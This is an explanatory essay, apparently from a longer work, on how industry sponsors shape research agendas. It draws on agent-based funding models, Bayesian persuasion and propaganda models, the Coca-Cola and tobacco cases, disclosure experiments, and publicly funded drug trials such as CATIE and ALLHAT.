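A sponsor can bias a field even when unsponsored researchers run as many experiments as before, because their work becomes a smaller share of the evidence and attracts fewer students.

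### When public funders reward productivity

Holman and Bruner next added a public funder, which they called the NSF after the US National Science Foundation, and tried two policies. Under the first, the NSF funded everyone who ran more than 75 experiments a round, regardless of who had paid for them. Under the second, it kept the same threshold but didn't count experiments the sponsor had paid for.

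In the simulation, rewarding total output made the field less reliable. Productivity is spread evenly between 50 and 100, so about half of the unsponsored researchers reach the threshold of 75. When a sponsor pays for 20 extra experiments, anyone above 55 reaches it, and about 90% of sponsored researchers qualify. So the public funder gives more money to the methods the sponsor chose, even though it has no preference between the treatments.

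Ignoring sponsored output significantly improved the field's chances. Public money then went to researchers whether or not their methods favored B, which reduced the sponsor's influence. The problem extends beyond theory, since many of the industry-funded researchers in the antiarrhythmic case also had grants from the National Institutes of Health.

### A sponsor that has to learn

In Holman and Bruner's model, the sponsor knows in advance how every researcher's method will perform, which no real company could know. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, thought this assumption might have produced the bias, so they built a simulation in which the sponsor has to learn how the methods perform.

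The simulation has 100 scientists, who test a hypothesis that is true but bad for the sponsor. Each scientist has a fixed chance of confirming it, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55. The sponsor keeps a score for each scientist, and becomes more likely to fund them again if a study it funded comes out in its favour and less likely if the study goes against it. Half the time it ignores the scores and chooses at random, because otherwise it might commit too early to someone who got a few favourable results by chance.

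The scientists begin with random beliefs. After each round they all add the new results to a running tally, and each believes whichever conclusion has more support. The simulation runs for 400 rounds.

Contrary to what Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had expected, the sponsor still disrupted the field. When methods were diverse enough, it could lead the scientists to the false conclusion. This is more impressive because the sponsor retains little past information. The learning rule sets how much weight new information gets, and at the value they chose, 1.05, each update almost entirely replaces the old score.

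They also tried a funder that picked scientists at random. When it was the only funder, all the scientists in the runs they plotted over time came to believe the truth. When both funders were active, the field had to be more diverse for the sponsor to mislead it, but the scientists took longer to agree on the truth and sometimes never did.

Random funding works in this model partly because the average scientist is right 55% of the time, so a random sample of studies tends to favour the truth. But in mid-1980s cardiology, most researchers were already measuring irregular beats, so a lottery would have paid mainly for more studies of them. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto didn't simulate a merit-based funder, so they can't say directly how much better a lottery would do than one. They do object that Holman and Bruner's improved NSF would need to know which research was sponsored, and that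 disclosure is often poor.

Their simulation has no newcomers or students, and its scientists learn only from funded studies. Its bias therefore comes entirely from which studies get done, whereas the bias in Holman and Bruner's simulation also comes from who trains the next generation. Both simulations produce bias, which is some reason to think the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary detail.

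### Evidence from real careers

An early grant can affect a researcher's career long after the money runs out. Mitchell and McCambridge (2021) interviewed seven alcohol researchers for *The ‘snowball effect’*, all of whom had first taken industry money early in their careers, between about 1970 and 2010. Several had met an industry funder through their PhD supervisor. The researchers mostly applied for the money themselves, the sums were fairly small, and all seven said the funders had not interfered with their research.

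But the first grant tended to lead to others. Five of the seven later accepted invitations to advise industry bodies, and some of these roles included helping to decide who got the next grants. All seven also later won money from governments, charities or other funders outside the industry. One used a small industry grant for an idea that was too new for the large research councils, then applied to a public body on the strength of it. Another said, "If I hadn't got that grant, my career would have looked very different".

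These accounts fit the simulation's assumption that a sponsor's help can later bring in public money. They don't show that the alcohol industry picked people for their methods, since the researchers mostly approached the funders and the study didn't compare them with rejected applicants. The evidence is also very limited, because it consists of seven people's memories of events from decades earlier. Industry money eventually hurt many of these researchers because colleagues came to distrust it, an effect the simulations don't include.

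Larger studies reviewed in *What, Me Worry?* (Holman 2021) suggest that the assumption holds up to a point. Academics who work with companies tend to publish more, and moderate involvement makes it easier for them to get public grants. But one study found that researchers' productivity fell once more than 30 to 40% of their projects involved industry, and another found that heavy involvement damaged their reputations among their peers. Holman and Bruner's simulation doesn't include any such limit on the benefits of sponsorship.

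### What the result depends on

The simulated researchers are honest, but they accept one another's results without checking whether a colleague counts the same thing as a success. Real cardiologists knew that a steady heartbeat was not the same as survival, and they argued about it. The sponsor would presumably have less influence if the simulated researchers could discount results from methods they distrusted, but they would have to know which methods to distrust.

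The simulated researchers also never change their methods. Winkle changed methods after seeing what the drugs could do to patients, and the established researchers who adopted the surrogate endpoint apparently did too. In the simulation, a method spreads only when newcomers copy it. Each round has a 2% chance of a departure, so replacing 20 people takes about 1,000 rounds. Cardiology changed its usual measure within about a decade, which seems too fast for retirement and training to explain. The manufacturers' conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs may have mattered more, and the simulation includes nothing like it.

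Frey and Seselja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that simulations of this kind do not tell us about actual science unless researchers first test how far the results survive changes in the assumptions. An essay on idealised models in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* defends them as counterexamples. Holman and Bruner's simulation is a counterexample to the common assumption that industry money can bias science only by corrupting scientists.

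This defence works, but it shows only that bias without corruption is possible. Similar results from other models help the case that it is common. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, used a different account of how scientists exchange arguments. In one version, the industry steers researchers towards experiments that are unlikely to teach them much, a pure form of agenda-shaping. In the other, it hides unwelcome results. Schöppl concludes that industry influence is a plausible threat even on very optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

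### Did the money cause the outcome?

Morganroth would probably have believed in the surrogate endpoint without industry funding. But the money could still mislead the field while going only to researchers who already agreed with the companies. In the simulation, we can run the same field with and without a sponsor, and it goes wrong more often with one. The money is then a cause of the field's error in the ordinary sense, even though it never caused anyone to adopt a method.

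Nobody can test how cardiology would have developed without industry money. Holman thinks it very likely that, without industry's influence, "such drugs would never have been used". That is too strong, because Lown's own group used antiarrhythmic drugs in high-risk patients. More plausibly, the companies' money helped spread the drugs to lower-risk patients. Holman also says that companies blacklisted researchers who raised concerns, whereas he and Bruner had written that companies simply declined to fund them. If companies did blacklist critics, they were punishing some researchers as well as selecting which ones to fund.

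The theory was also popular for reasons largely unrelated to sponsors. In a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, John Hampton recalled a trial of another antiarrhythmic drug, lorcainide, that his team in Nottingham planned in about 1980. The drug reduced serious irregular beats, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. The team attributed the difference to chance because they had not set out to measure deaths. Several journals rejected the paper, which did not appear until 1993. Hampton blames the delay on medical fashion and the journals' lack of interest, and says the company dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial.

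His team chose to study heart rhythm before the surrogate endpoint had become standard, so the companies' spending in the 1980s can't have started the trend, but it could have kept it going. The sugar industry's Harvard reviewers also held their views before the industry paid them, but most heart researchers already blamed fat for heart disease, so choosing those reviewers probably changed little. Opinion on the heart drugs was more divided, and the companies were paying for many of the studies that might have settled the question.

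Holman suggests that historians compare how much the two camps in cardiology published, and in which journals. If the sponsored researchers published more papers in better journals, the usual measures of merit favored the weaker science, much as the simulated NSF did. If their work appeared mostly in minor journals, the drugs probably succeeded more because of marketing.

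## Can accurate results mislead a careful reader?

Accurate results can mislead a careful reader if a sponsor has chosen which questions were studied or which results the reader sees. The researchers in Holman and Bruner's simulation went wrong partly because they took one another's results at face value. But philosophers and economists have built models in which the reader draws the right conclusion from each piece of evidence and the sponsor still gains, in some cases even when the reader knows what the sponsor wants.

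### Coca-Cola and exercise

The main example in O'Connor and Freeborn's *Industrial Distraction* (2025) is Coca-Cola. There was good evidence that sugary drinks contribute to weight gain, diabetes and heart disease, and the company could hardly deny it. Instead, it funded research on how exercise affects weight and health, and publicised similar research that it hadn't funded. Cigarette companies had used the same tactic, industrial distraction, earlier when they drew attention to asbestos and air pollution.

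Coca-Cola also funded the Global Energy Balance Network, an international group of researchers. Susan Greenhalgh, who wrote a book about the episode, told the Duke World Food Policy Center that the network promoted "energy balance", the idea that weight depends on calories eaten and burned. O'Connor and Freeborn describe its message more bluntly, as the claim that exercise is the best way to lose weight. The *New York Times* published an exposé of the network in 2015. Two years later the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the company's influence on the science of sugar and obesity, but did not accuse the researchers of fraud or bad work.

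Northeastern University (2025), where Freeborn teaches, said his argument concerns accurate research that is "intended to mislead". That description is a little unfair to the scientists, because the sponsor may intend to mislead while a physiologist who measures how exercise affects body weight may simply want to know the answer.

For *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri and colleagues searched the websites of ten large food companies and traced 204 publications from 37 research projects, all funded by Coca-Cola or Mars. About 40% of the work concerned physical activity and 10% the highly processed foods that both sponsors sell.

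The two sponsors' publications differed in topic, which the combined figures do not show. Of the 24 publications from Mars projects, 23 concerned nutrients and one physical activity. Mars funded research on cocoa, so it had good reason to study what cocoa contains. Without the Mars publications, the share on physical activity rises to about 46%.

Another tenth of the publications concerned research methods. Coca-Cola supported one that assessed published reviews of sugary drinks and health and found that the reviews made too little use of systematic methods. The criticism may well be fair, but Coca-Cola had an obvious interest in funding it.

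Coca-Cola also took an interest in scientific meetings. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*, which analyses e-mails from 2012 to 2014, describes framing public health debates as one of the food industry's key political strategies.

### How one cause explains away another

If you start sneezing, you may suspect a cold. If you then learn that the pollen count is high, you should suspect a cold a little less, even though pollen doesn't prevent colds, because pollen could account for the sneezing. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and O'Connor and Freeborn think industrial distraction relies on it.

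In their example, a reader considers two possible causes of a rise in obesity. She gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that sugary drinks cause obesity and 0.4 to the claim that inactivity does, and treats the two claims as independent. If neither is true, the probability of a rise is 0.1. If one is true it is 0.8, and if both are true it is 0.9. Multiplying the probability of each combination by the chance of a rise gives the last column:

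| Drinks a cause? | Inactivity a cause? | Probability beforehand | Chance of a rise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| No | No | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 0.656, the probability that obesity rises. The reader then sees that obesity has risen. Drinks are a cause in the first two rows, which make up 0.504 of the 0.656, so her belief in the drinks goes up from 0.6 to 0.77. Her belief in inactivity goes up too, from 0.4 to 0.52.

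Next, she concludes from sound studies that inactivity is a cause. Only the first and third rows remain, and their probabilities add up to 0.344. The drinks are a cause in one of those rows, which has a probability of 0.216, so her belief that the drinks are a cause falls to 0.216/0.344, or about 0.63, even though nobody has told her anything about drinks.

Her final belief is still slightly above the 0.6 she started with, but the exercise studies have reversed most of the increase that came from learning about the rise in obesity. This could easily change a decision. A health minister who would tax sugary drinks at a probability of 0.7 or more would have taxed them before reading the exercise studies but not after.

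The result depends on how the causes combine. In the example, either cause is nearly enough alone, so a second adds little. Suppose instead that the chance of a rise were 0.2 with one cause and 0.9 with both. Confirming inactivity would then raise the probability that the drinks are a cause from 0.84 to 0.87, because inactivity would have most of its effect in combination with the drinks. A company whose product made another hazard much worse would therefore be unwise to publicise that hazard.

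Most people already accept that both sugary drinks and inactivity matter, but disagree about how much. O'Connor and Freeborn cover this case in a second version of their example. The reader is 80% sure that people drink a lot of sugary drinks and 80% sure that they are inactive, and thinks obesity has a 0.8 chance of rising with either habit alone. She then learns that inactivity is more harmful than she had thought, with the chance at 0.9 for inactivity alone and 0.95 for both habits together. If her overall estimate that obesity will rise stays the same, her figure for drinks alone falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

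This version is less convincing because the drop comes from an assumption. The reader could just as consistently keep her estimate for the drinks and conclude that a rise in obesity was more likely than she had thought. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the problem has no single answer unless they specify which beliefs the evidence does not change.

A company can also draw attention to the side effects of a policy it dislikes. Wind farms, for example, kill some birds. Suppose a reader values a reduction in global warming at 1 and harm to birds at −1, and thinks that more wind power has a 0.8 chance of causing the first and a 0.5 chance of causing the second. Her expected value is 0.3, so she supports wind power. Accurate research then raises her estimate of the chance of harm to birds to 0.9, the expected value falls to −0.1, and she changes her mind. Harm to birds is a reasonable concern,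 but she has left out the birds that fossil fuels kill, and O'Connor and Freeborn cite evidence that this harm is much more serious.

### Correct reasoning from true facts

A natural objection is that nothing has gone wrong. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, the reader learned this from good studies, and she adjusted her other beliefs correctly. More true information should make her better informed.

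The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If the studies had ruled out inactivity as a cause, her belief that the drinks were a cause would have risen to 0.92. Before the studies, she gave inactivity a probability of 0.52, so her expected belief about the drinks was 0.52 × 0.63 + 0.48 × 0.92 = 0.77, the same as her belief at the time. So she can't expect research on inactivity to move her in the company's favour.

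But the company may know better than she does how such studies are likely to turn out. If it is fairly sure that exercise research will implicate inactivity, it can expect her to blame the drinks less. O'Connor and Freeborn say that companies pick causes the public isn't thinking about, so that accurate news about them will change what people believe.

Suppose the drinks really are a cause. The exercise studies have then moved the reader further from the truth about drinks, even though they taught her something true about inactivity. A good study of the drinks would have brought her belief close to 1, whatever she thought about inactivity, and the minister would have introduced the tax. The harm therefore comes from the missing study, and it would be a mistake to look for it in the exercise research. (If the drinks were harmless, the same exercise studies would have moved her closer to the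 truth.)

This account fits Coca-Cola only in part, because other researchers had already studied sugary drinks. Food companies also didn't pay for most nutrition research. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites figures showing that they were involved in 13.4% of the original articles published in highly cited nutrition journals in 2018. A reader who searched the literature could have found plenty of evidence about the drinks, so the distraction would have worked mainly on people who saw the publicity and didn't search. That group includes most voters and probably many ministers.

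Such readers treat the studies they hear about as a fair sample of all studies, a mistake that the model leaves out. O'Connor and Freeborn point out that people also tend to believe a claim more when they hear it repeated, so real readers may be easier to distract than the ideal reader.

### The prosecutor who must tell the truth

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a sponsor can gain even when the reader knows its motive, knows exactly how it designed its study, and can be sure that it reported the result honestly.

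In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two kinds of error equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing, for example, which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. He must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

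Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, because each is probably innocent. She is right about the 70 who are innocent and wrong about the 30 who are guilty. With a perfect investigation, she would convict exactly those 30.

The prosecutor can get more convictions from a weaker test. Suppose he checks only whether the defendant was in town on the day of the crime. All 30 guilty defendants were, and so were 30 of the 70 innocent ones. (Kamenica and Gentzkow give the probability for an innocent defendant as 3/7.) The results are:

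- 60 defendants were in town. Half of them are guilty, so the judge has no reason to prefer acquittal, and in the model she convicts them all.
- 40 defendants were elsewhere. All of them are innocent, and she acquits them.

The judge convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. With no investigation, she would also have decided 70 correctly, but her errors would have been freeing 30 guilty people instead of convicting 30 innocent ones.

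This doesn't depend much on how the judge breaks a tie. If only 29 innocent defendants had been in town, 30 of the 59 would be guilty, so she would prefer to convict them and would be right 71 times.

The prosecutor hasn't changed the judge's beliefs on average. She thinks 60 defendants each have a 50% chance of being guilty and the other 40 have no chance, which averages to the 30% she began with. He gains because she has to either convict or acquit. She would have acquitted the 40 anyway, so he loses nothing by making her certain they are innocent, and doing so lets him raise her belief about the other 60 just to the point where she convicts.

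A drug company is in a similar position to the prosecutor when a regulator must approve or reject its drug. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medical research as a setting that fits their assumptions well, because companies must register a trial's design before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide or alter results, but the prosecutor in their model does neither.

Sponsors gain less when the decision is a matter of degree. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobby that commissions a study for a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale and chooses her best estimate of what is good for society. The lobby wants a weighted average of what is good for society and a fixed target of its own. It does best by paying for a study that reveals everything if society's good has more weight, and by paying for no study if its own target does. A study that reveals only part of the truth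 is never better than both options.

They therefore suggest that where industries pay for biased studies, the intended readers may not be fully rational, or the industries may be able to distort the results. They also acknowledge that real incentives may differ from those in this simple model. That seems quite likely, since many of the decisions that matter to a company, such as whether a court finds a manufacturer liable, are closer to the judge's yes-or-no decision than to the politician's.

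### Passing on other people's results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a propagandist who only passes on other people's published results, without doing any research or paying any scientists.

The scientists test treatments and share results much as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, but here an old treatment works half the time and a new one slightly more often. They usually come to agree that the new treatment is better. Policy makers, who do no experiments, start out sceptical of the new treatment, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. The propagandist wants them to stay with the old treatment, so in each round he sends them every result from any of the scientists that happens to favour the old treatment.

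The propagandist almost always has misleading studies to send, because small studies often come out wrong by chance. In one set of simulations, 20 scientists each run ten trials a round, and the new treatment works 55% of the time. The average study has one more success than failures, but about 26% of studies have more failures than successes, by about three on average. If all 20 scientists test the new treatment, the propagandist can expect about five such studies a round, with about 16 more failures than successes in total.

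A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists hears, on average, about ten more successes than failures. The propagandist sends her 16 more failures than successes, so she moves towards the wrong answer. If she listened to all 20 scientists, she would hear about 20 extra successes against the propagandist's 16 extra failures and would slowly approach the truth. Weatherall and colleagues found that policy makers could become nearly certain that the old treatment was better while the scientists became nearly certain of the opposite.

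Adding more scientists doesn't necessarily help. If the field grows to 40 scientists and the policy maker still listens to ten, the propagandist has twice as many misleading results to send her. Larger studies do help, because each is less likely to mislead. If the 200 trials in each round were split between two studies of 100, each study would have about a 13% chance of coming out against the new treatment, and the propagandist would often have nothing to send.

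Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run his own studies and publish only the ones that suited him. This worked too, especially when he split his budget into many tiny studies. But they think passing on other people's work is often more effective when the field is large and the question is hard. It is also cheaper, and readers can't dismiss the results as company research.

Someone with no stake in the result can have the same effect, but more weakly. When a simulated journalist reported one result on each side in every round, the policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw all the results. *Industrial Distraction*, which O'Connor also co-wrote, proposes that the law should make companies publish appropriate context alongside distracting research, on the model of journalistic balance. The simulation raises a problem for that proposal,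 although it tested a different kind of balance. The journalist gives equal space to good evidence and chance results on one question, whereas Coca-Cola would have to mention a second question, about soda and diabetes.

### What a reader can correct for

Some of these problems can be fixed. The policy maker in the simulation hears some results twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist, and counts them twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists. He could not mislead a policy maker who listened to all of them, because he could only send her results she already had.

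Knowing how many studies exist can help even a reader who sees only the propagandist's selection. Suppose he sends her five results against the new treatment, with 15 more failures than successes in total. At face value, these results are about 20 times as likely if the treatment works 45% of the time as if it works 55% of the time. But if she knows that 20 scientists ran studies and that he forwards every unfavourable result, she can also consider how many he sent. She would expect about ten if the treatment worked 45% of the time. Receiving only five is about 15 times as likely if it works 55% of the time, so the five results now support the new treatment.

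To make that correction, the reader must know how many studies there were and how the propagandist chose among them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers could adjust for filtered evidence in a similar way, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

The reader also has to know that a study has a sponsor. Coca-Cola published a "Transparency List" of the research it had funded in the United States. According to *The physical activity and nutrition-related corporate social responsibility initiatives*, however, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler found 471 authors, across 128 studies, who were not on the list. In the sample Fabbri and colleagues traced, nearly a third of the publications disclosed no funding from Coca-Cola or Mars, though some of these may not have received any.

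Even a reader who knows about the sponsor and adjusts correctly can be worse off than with an honest study. Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a researcher who secretly knows how well a treatment works in one of two places and decides where to hold the trial. In a simplified version, the treatment helps either everyone in Milan or no one there, with equal probability, and the same is true of Copenhagen. The company knows only whether it works in Milan. If it does, the company holds the trial there, and otherwise it holds the trial in Copenhagen.

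The trial succeeds if the treatment works in either city, which happens in three of the four equally likely cases. The treatment helps everybody in one of those three cases and half the population in the other two. A regulator who knows the company picked the city to get a success would therefore infer from one that the treatment helps two-thirds of people on average. If the company had picked the city at random, the regulator could infer an average of three-quarters.

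If the regulator requires an expected benefit of 70%, it now has to reject a treatment it would have approved after a success in a randomly chosen city. The company loses too, because nobody will believe its good result. If the regulator requires only 60%, it still approves the treatment after a success, and the company gets approval more often than it would with an honest trial. The regulator has discounted the evidence correctly, but it can't recover what it would have learned from a trial in a randomly chosen city.

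A reader can do better by gathering more evidence. To the judge, each of the 60 defendants who were in town is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so even a poor second test is useful. If an independent test gave the right answer 60% of the time, she could expect to be right about 36 of the 60 instead of 30. A prosecutor who expected her to use a second test might design his own investigation differently.

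The judge could also set her standard in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she could bind herself to acquit whenever any doubt remained, the prosecutor would do best to run the perfect investigation. If she instead convicted whenever guilt was at least 90% likely, he could get only three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, and she would be right 97 times out of 100. Such a rule is hard to keep when a defendant is probably guilty but the evidence falls short of the standard.

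A reader can also learn a little from what a sponsor doesn't study. If Coca-Cola pays for dozens of papers on exercise and few on soda, she may reasonably suspect that it expects unfavorable results from soda research. But the company might also be avoiding the subject because its critics would dismiss whatever it found. In either case, she could learn how much a can of soda a day raises the risk of diabetes only from a study of people who drink soda.

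## Which safeguards failed, and what corrected the record?

Peer review, advisory boards, disclosure and the freedom to publish did not stop sponsors from shaping research agendas, mainly because all four deal with studies that somebody has already proposed. Lawsuits that forced tobacco companies to open their files did more, and so did public money for trials that drug companies had little reason to run. Other arrangements look promising, but researchers have tested very few.

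### Referees and advisory boards

Callender (2024) argues in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that ordinary academic controls often can't stop a sponsor from steering research by picking topics and researchers, because the resulting work can be good enough to pass review. That is a fair assessment of journal referees, but an advisory board might do better because it sees many proposals together and can notice that none of them addresses the main question.

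The Council for Tobacco Research had a distinguished board, but its members could rank only the proposals they were given and had no vote on projects that went through the lawyers. The Center for Indoor Air Research could also fund work without consulting its scientific advisers. In 1993 its directors approved $1.2 million for a study of secondhand smoke as a "directed" project, a category that bypassed those advisers, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*.

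A board also lends a sponsor its reputation. *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991) reports that the council's 13 board members had repeated opportunities to say whether smoking causes lung cancer. Only four responded, all saying that it does. Two others had said so in their professional publications. The silence of the other seven was convenient for companies that still called the question open, though it doesn't show that those members doubted the link.

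*When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* recounts a joke that Gordon Sato, who sat on the board, used to defend the arrangement. A dean scolds the obstetrician Ignaz Semmelweis for taking money from a condom manufacturer, and Semmelweis replies that he has a machine in his basement that turns dirty money into clean money. Sato's point was that how research money is used matters more than where it comes from. He may well be right about a single grant. But the industry also chose to send its money through a council that spent little on studying how often smokers fall ill, and grantees could not change that, however careful their work.

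### The freedom to publish

Callender divides the freedom to do research into the freedom to choose a topic, a method, one's own conclusions, and whether to publish. Many academics accept money from a funder who chooses the topic, as long as the funder leaves the other three choices to them. This is a good defence against altered or hidden results, but funders only need to choose the topic to shape the research agenda.

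The other freedoms can also be weaker than they look. Lisa Bero told the National Academies workshop about a survey of academics who had led industry-funded drug trials. Of the 80 who commented, only 33% said the author had the final say on what appeared in the publication. Studies reviewed in *What, Me Worry?* found that researchers with industry funding were twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data or materials, and twice as likely to delay publication. Some of those delays probably protect patents and are unrelated to unwelcome findings.

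### Does disclosure change readers' judgement?

Most medical journals now require authors to declare who paid them, on the theory that readers will then take the funding into account. The best test of this theory is *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), which randomly varied whether referees at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* received the authors' declarations. Each manuscript in the main analysis had at least one referee who received them and one who didn't.

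The declarations made no detectable difference to referees' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, referees who received them gave an average score of 2.74, and the others gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the informed referees averaged 2.96 and the others 2.85, so the informed referees were, if anything, slightly more favorable. Yet the referees said in a later survey that conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them.

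The referees may have been right. They were scoring quality, and Cochrane's review found that sponsored studies do about as well as others on the standard checks. Marking down a competent trial because a company had paid for it might have been unfair. But the referees' form had no obvious place to object that the company had chosen a weak comparator for its whole programme of trials.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, got a similar result from 395 Dutch psychiatrists, who each read one abstract about an invented antipsychotic, "vinquerine". They rated the abstract's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it said a company had funded the trial and 4.76 when it mentioned no such funding, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10 on average, that drug companies can influence study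 results, but apparently didn't apply this belief to the abstract they had just read. An earlier trial among French general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence of a large effect.

Other experiments contradict this. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 study in which 269 American doctors each read three abstracts about made-up drugs. The doctors found industry-funded trials less credible than equally rigorous trials with public funding or no stated funder. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found that hospital clinicians rated an antidepressant study about 31% lower when its lead researcher had several conflicts of interest.

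The results probably differ partly because some disclosures were more noticeable than others. A doctor who reads three abstracts with three different funders can guess what the experiment is about, and several conflicts attached to one researcher are hard to miss. John and colleagues make a similar point about artificial studies. Their own result is the better guide to what disclosure does in practice because it comes from real referees reviewing real manuscripts.

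Declarations are also often incomplete. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham et al., 2025) reviews studies that compared authors' declarations with other records, usually a public database of company payments. The share of declarations that matched completely ranged from 1% to 94% across the studies. One study looked at doctors who had each received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices. Only 15% of them consistently named the company in their papers.

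Full disclosure would still tell a reader only about the studies that exist.

### How lawsuits opened the tobacco files

The first big release was a leak in 1994, when an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* drew on these papers, among others, a year later.

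The same year, the state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the cigarette makers. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and the plaintiffs demanded tens of millions of pages. The companies tried to withhold many of them as confidential communications with lawyers. But that protection does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, and the court ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of the disputed documents. Putting lawyers in charge of research had therefore given the companies less secrecy than they expected.

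Minnesota's May 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies kept their documents in depositories that the public could visit, although parties that settle a lawsuit often agree to keep the evidence private. A settlement with 46 other states that November required the companies to put their documents online. UCSF's *Analysis of Tobacco Industry Documents* puts the collection at more than 83 million pages. The project also uses government records, press coverage and interviews to check whether the companies carried out the plans in their files and what effect the plans had. This is sensible because an executive's memo may exaggerate what he could achieve.

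The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds designed the 16 Cities Study, a directed project of 1993, to oppose a proposed federal limit on smoking at work. More than 1,500 non-smokers wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day. The paper, published in 1996, concluded that people breathed two to four times as much secondhand smoke at home as at work. It did not disclose the company's full role in the research, which is known from the documents.

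Many of the "smoking workplaces" in the study restricted smoking to certain areas, and in some of them the volunteers had seen nobody smoke. This lowered the workplace average. In 2006, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz regrouped the study's figures and reached a conclusion quite different from the one the industry had publicised. They found that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers, and nearly eliminate it for most other people.

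Matt Myers, a lawyer for health groups, had spotted part of the problem at a public hearing in January 1995, when he asked why the researchers had left out the volunteers' counts of nearby cigarettes. Roger Jenkins, the study's lead scientist, replied that he doubted the value of self-reported counts. A critic could therefore question the analysis without the secret documents, but those documents revealed who had designed the study and why, which neither people at the hearing nor the journal's readers had fully learned.

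Litigation is a slow and unreliable safeguard. The Minnesota settlement came 44 years after the "Frank Statement", and it depended on a state being able to claim the cost of treating sick smokers. Nobody forced the sugar industry to open its files in this way. The tobacco documents explain why some studies are missing, but other people still had to do those studies.

### Two trials that public money paid for

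Public funders can fill a gap in the research directly, but only if they choose the question themselves. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public funder that simply rewarded productive researchers strengthened the sponsor's influence.

The US National Institute of Mental Health chose the question for CATIE, an antipsychotic trial that cost about $43 million. By 2000 the newer antipsychotics had largely displaced the older ones, although they were far more expensive. The newer drugs' makers had little to gain from comparing them all with a cheap drug from the 1950s. CATIE's researchers randomly assigned 1,493 people with schizophrenia, at 57 American sites, to one of several newer drugs or to perphenazine, an older one, and followed them for up to 18 months.

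The main outcome was how long patients stayed on the drug they were given, because patients stop a drug when it doesn't work, when they can't tolerate it, or when they simply decide to. Most stopped, whatever they were taking:

| Drug | Stopped within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% |
| Risperidone | 74% |
| Perphenazine | 75% |
| Ziprasidone | 79% |
| Quetiapine | 82% |

Olanzapine did best but caused the most weight gain, and its lead over perphenazine fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The other newer drugs did no better than perphenazine, which was unwelcome news for their makers but useful to anyone paying for the drugs.

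Doctors in CATIE could prescribe up to 30 mg of olanzapine a day, above the usual maximum of 20 mg, and critics thought this favoured olanzapine. The researchers also kept patients who already had tardive dyskinesia, a lasting movement disorder, out of the perphenazine group, which may have made the older drug look safer. A public sponsor can still choose doses and patients badly, but it doesn't gain when a particular drug does better.

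In ALLHAT, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute similarly tested whether newer blood pressure drugs prevented heart attacks better than chlorthalidone, an old and very cheap diuretic. The main comparison, published in 2002, covered 33,357 people aged 55 or over with high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. They took chlorthalidone, amlodipine or lisinopril, and researchers followed them for about five years on average.

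Over six years, 11.5% of people on chlorthalidone, the diuretic, had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, compared with 11.3% on amlodipine and 11.4% on lisinopril. Heart failure was less common on chlorthalidone, at 7.7%, than on amlodipine (10.2%) or lisinopril (8.7%). The institute had stopped testing a fourth drug, doxazosin, in 2000 because patients on it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on chlorthalidone, although it lowered their blood pressure nearly as well. Doctors had been misled by relying on blood pressure to judge doxazosin, much as they had been by relying on heart rhythm to judge the drugs in CAST.

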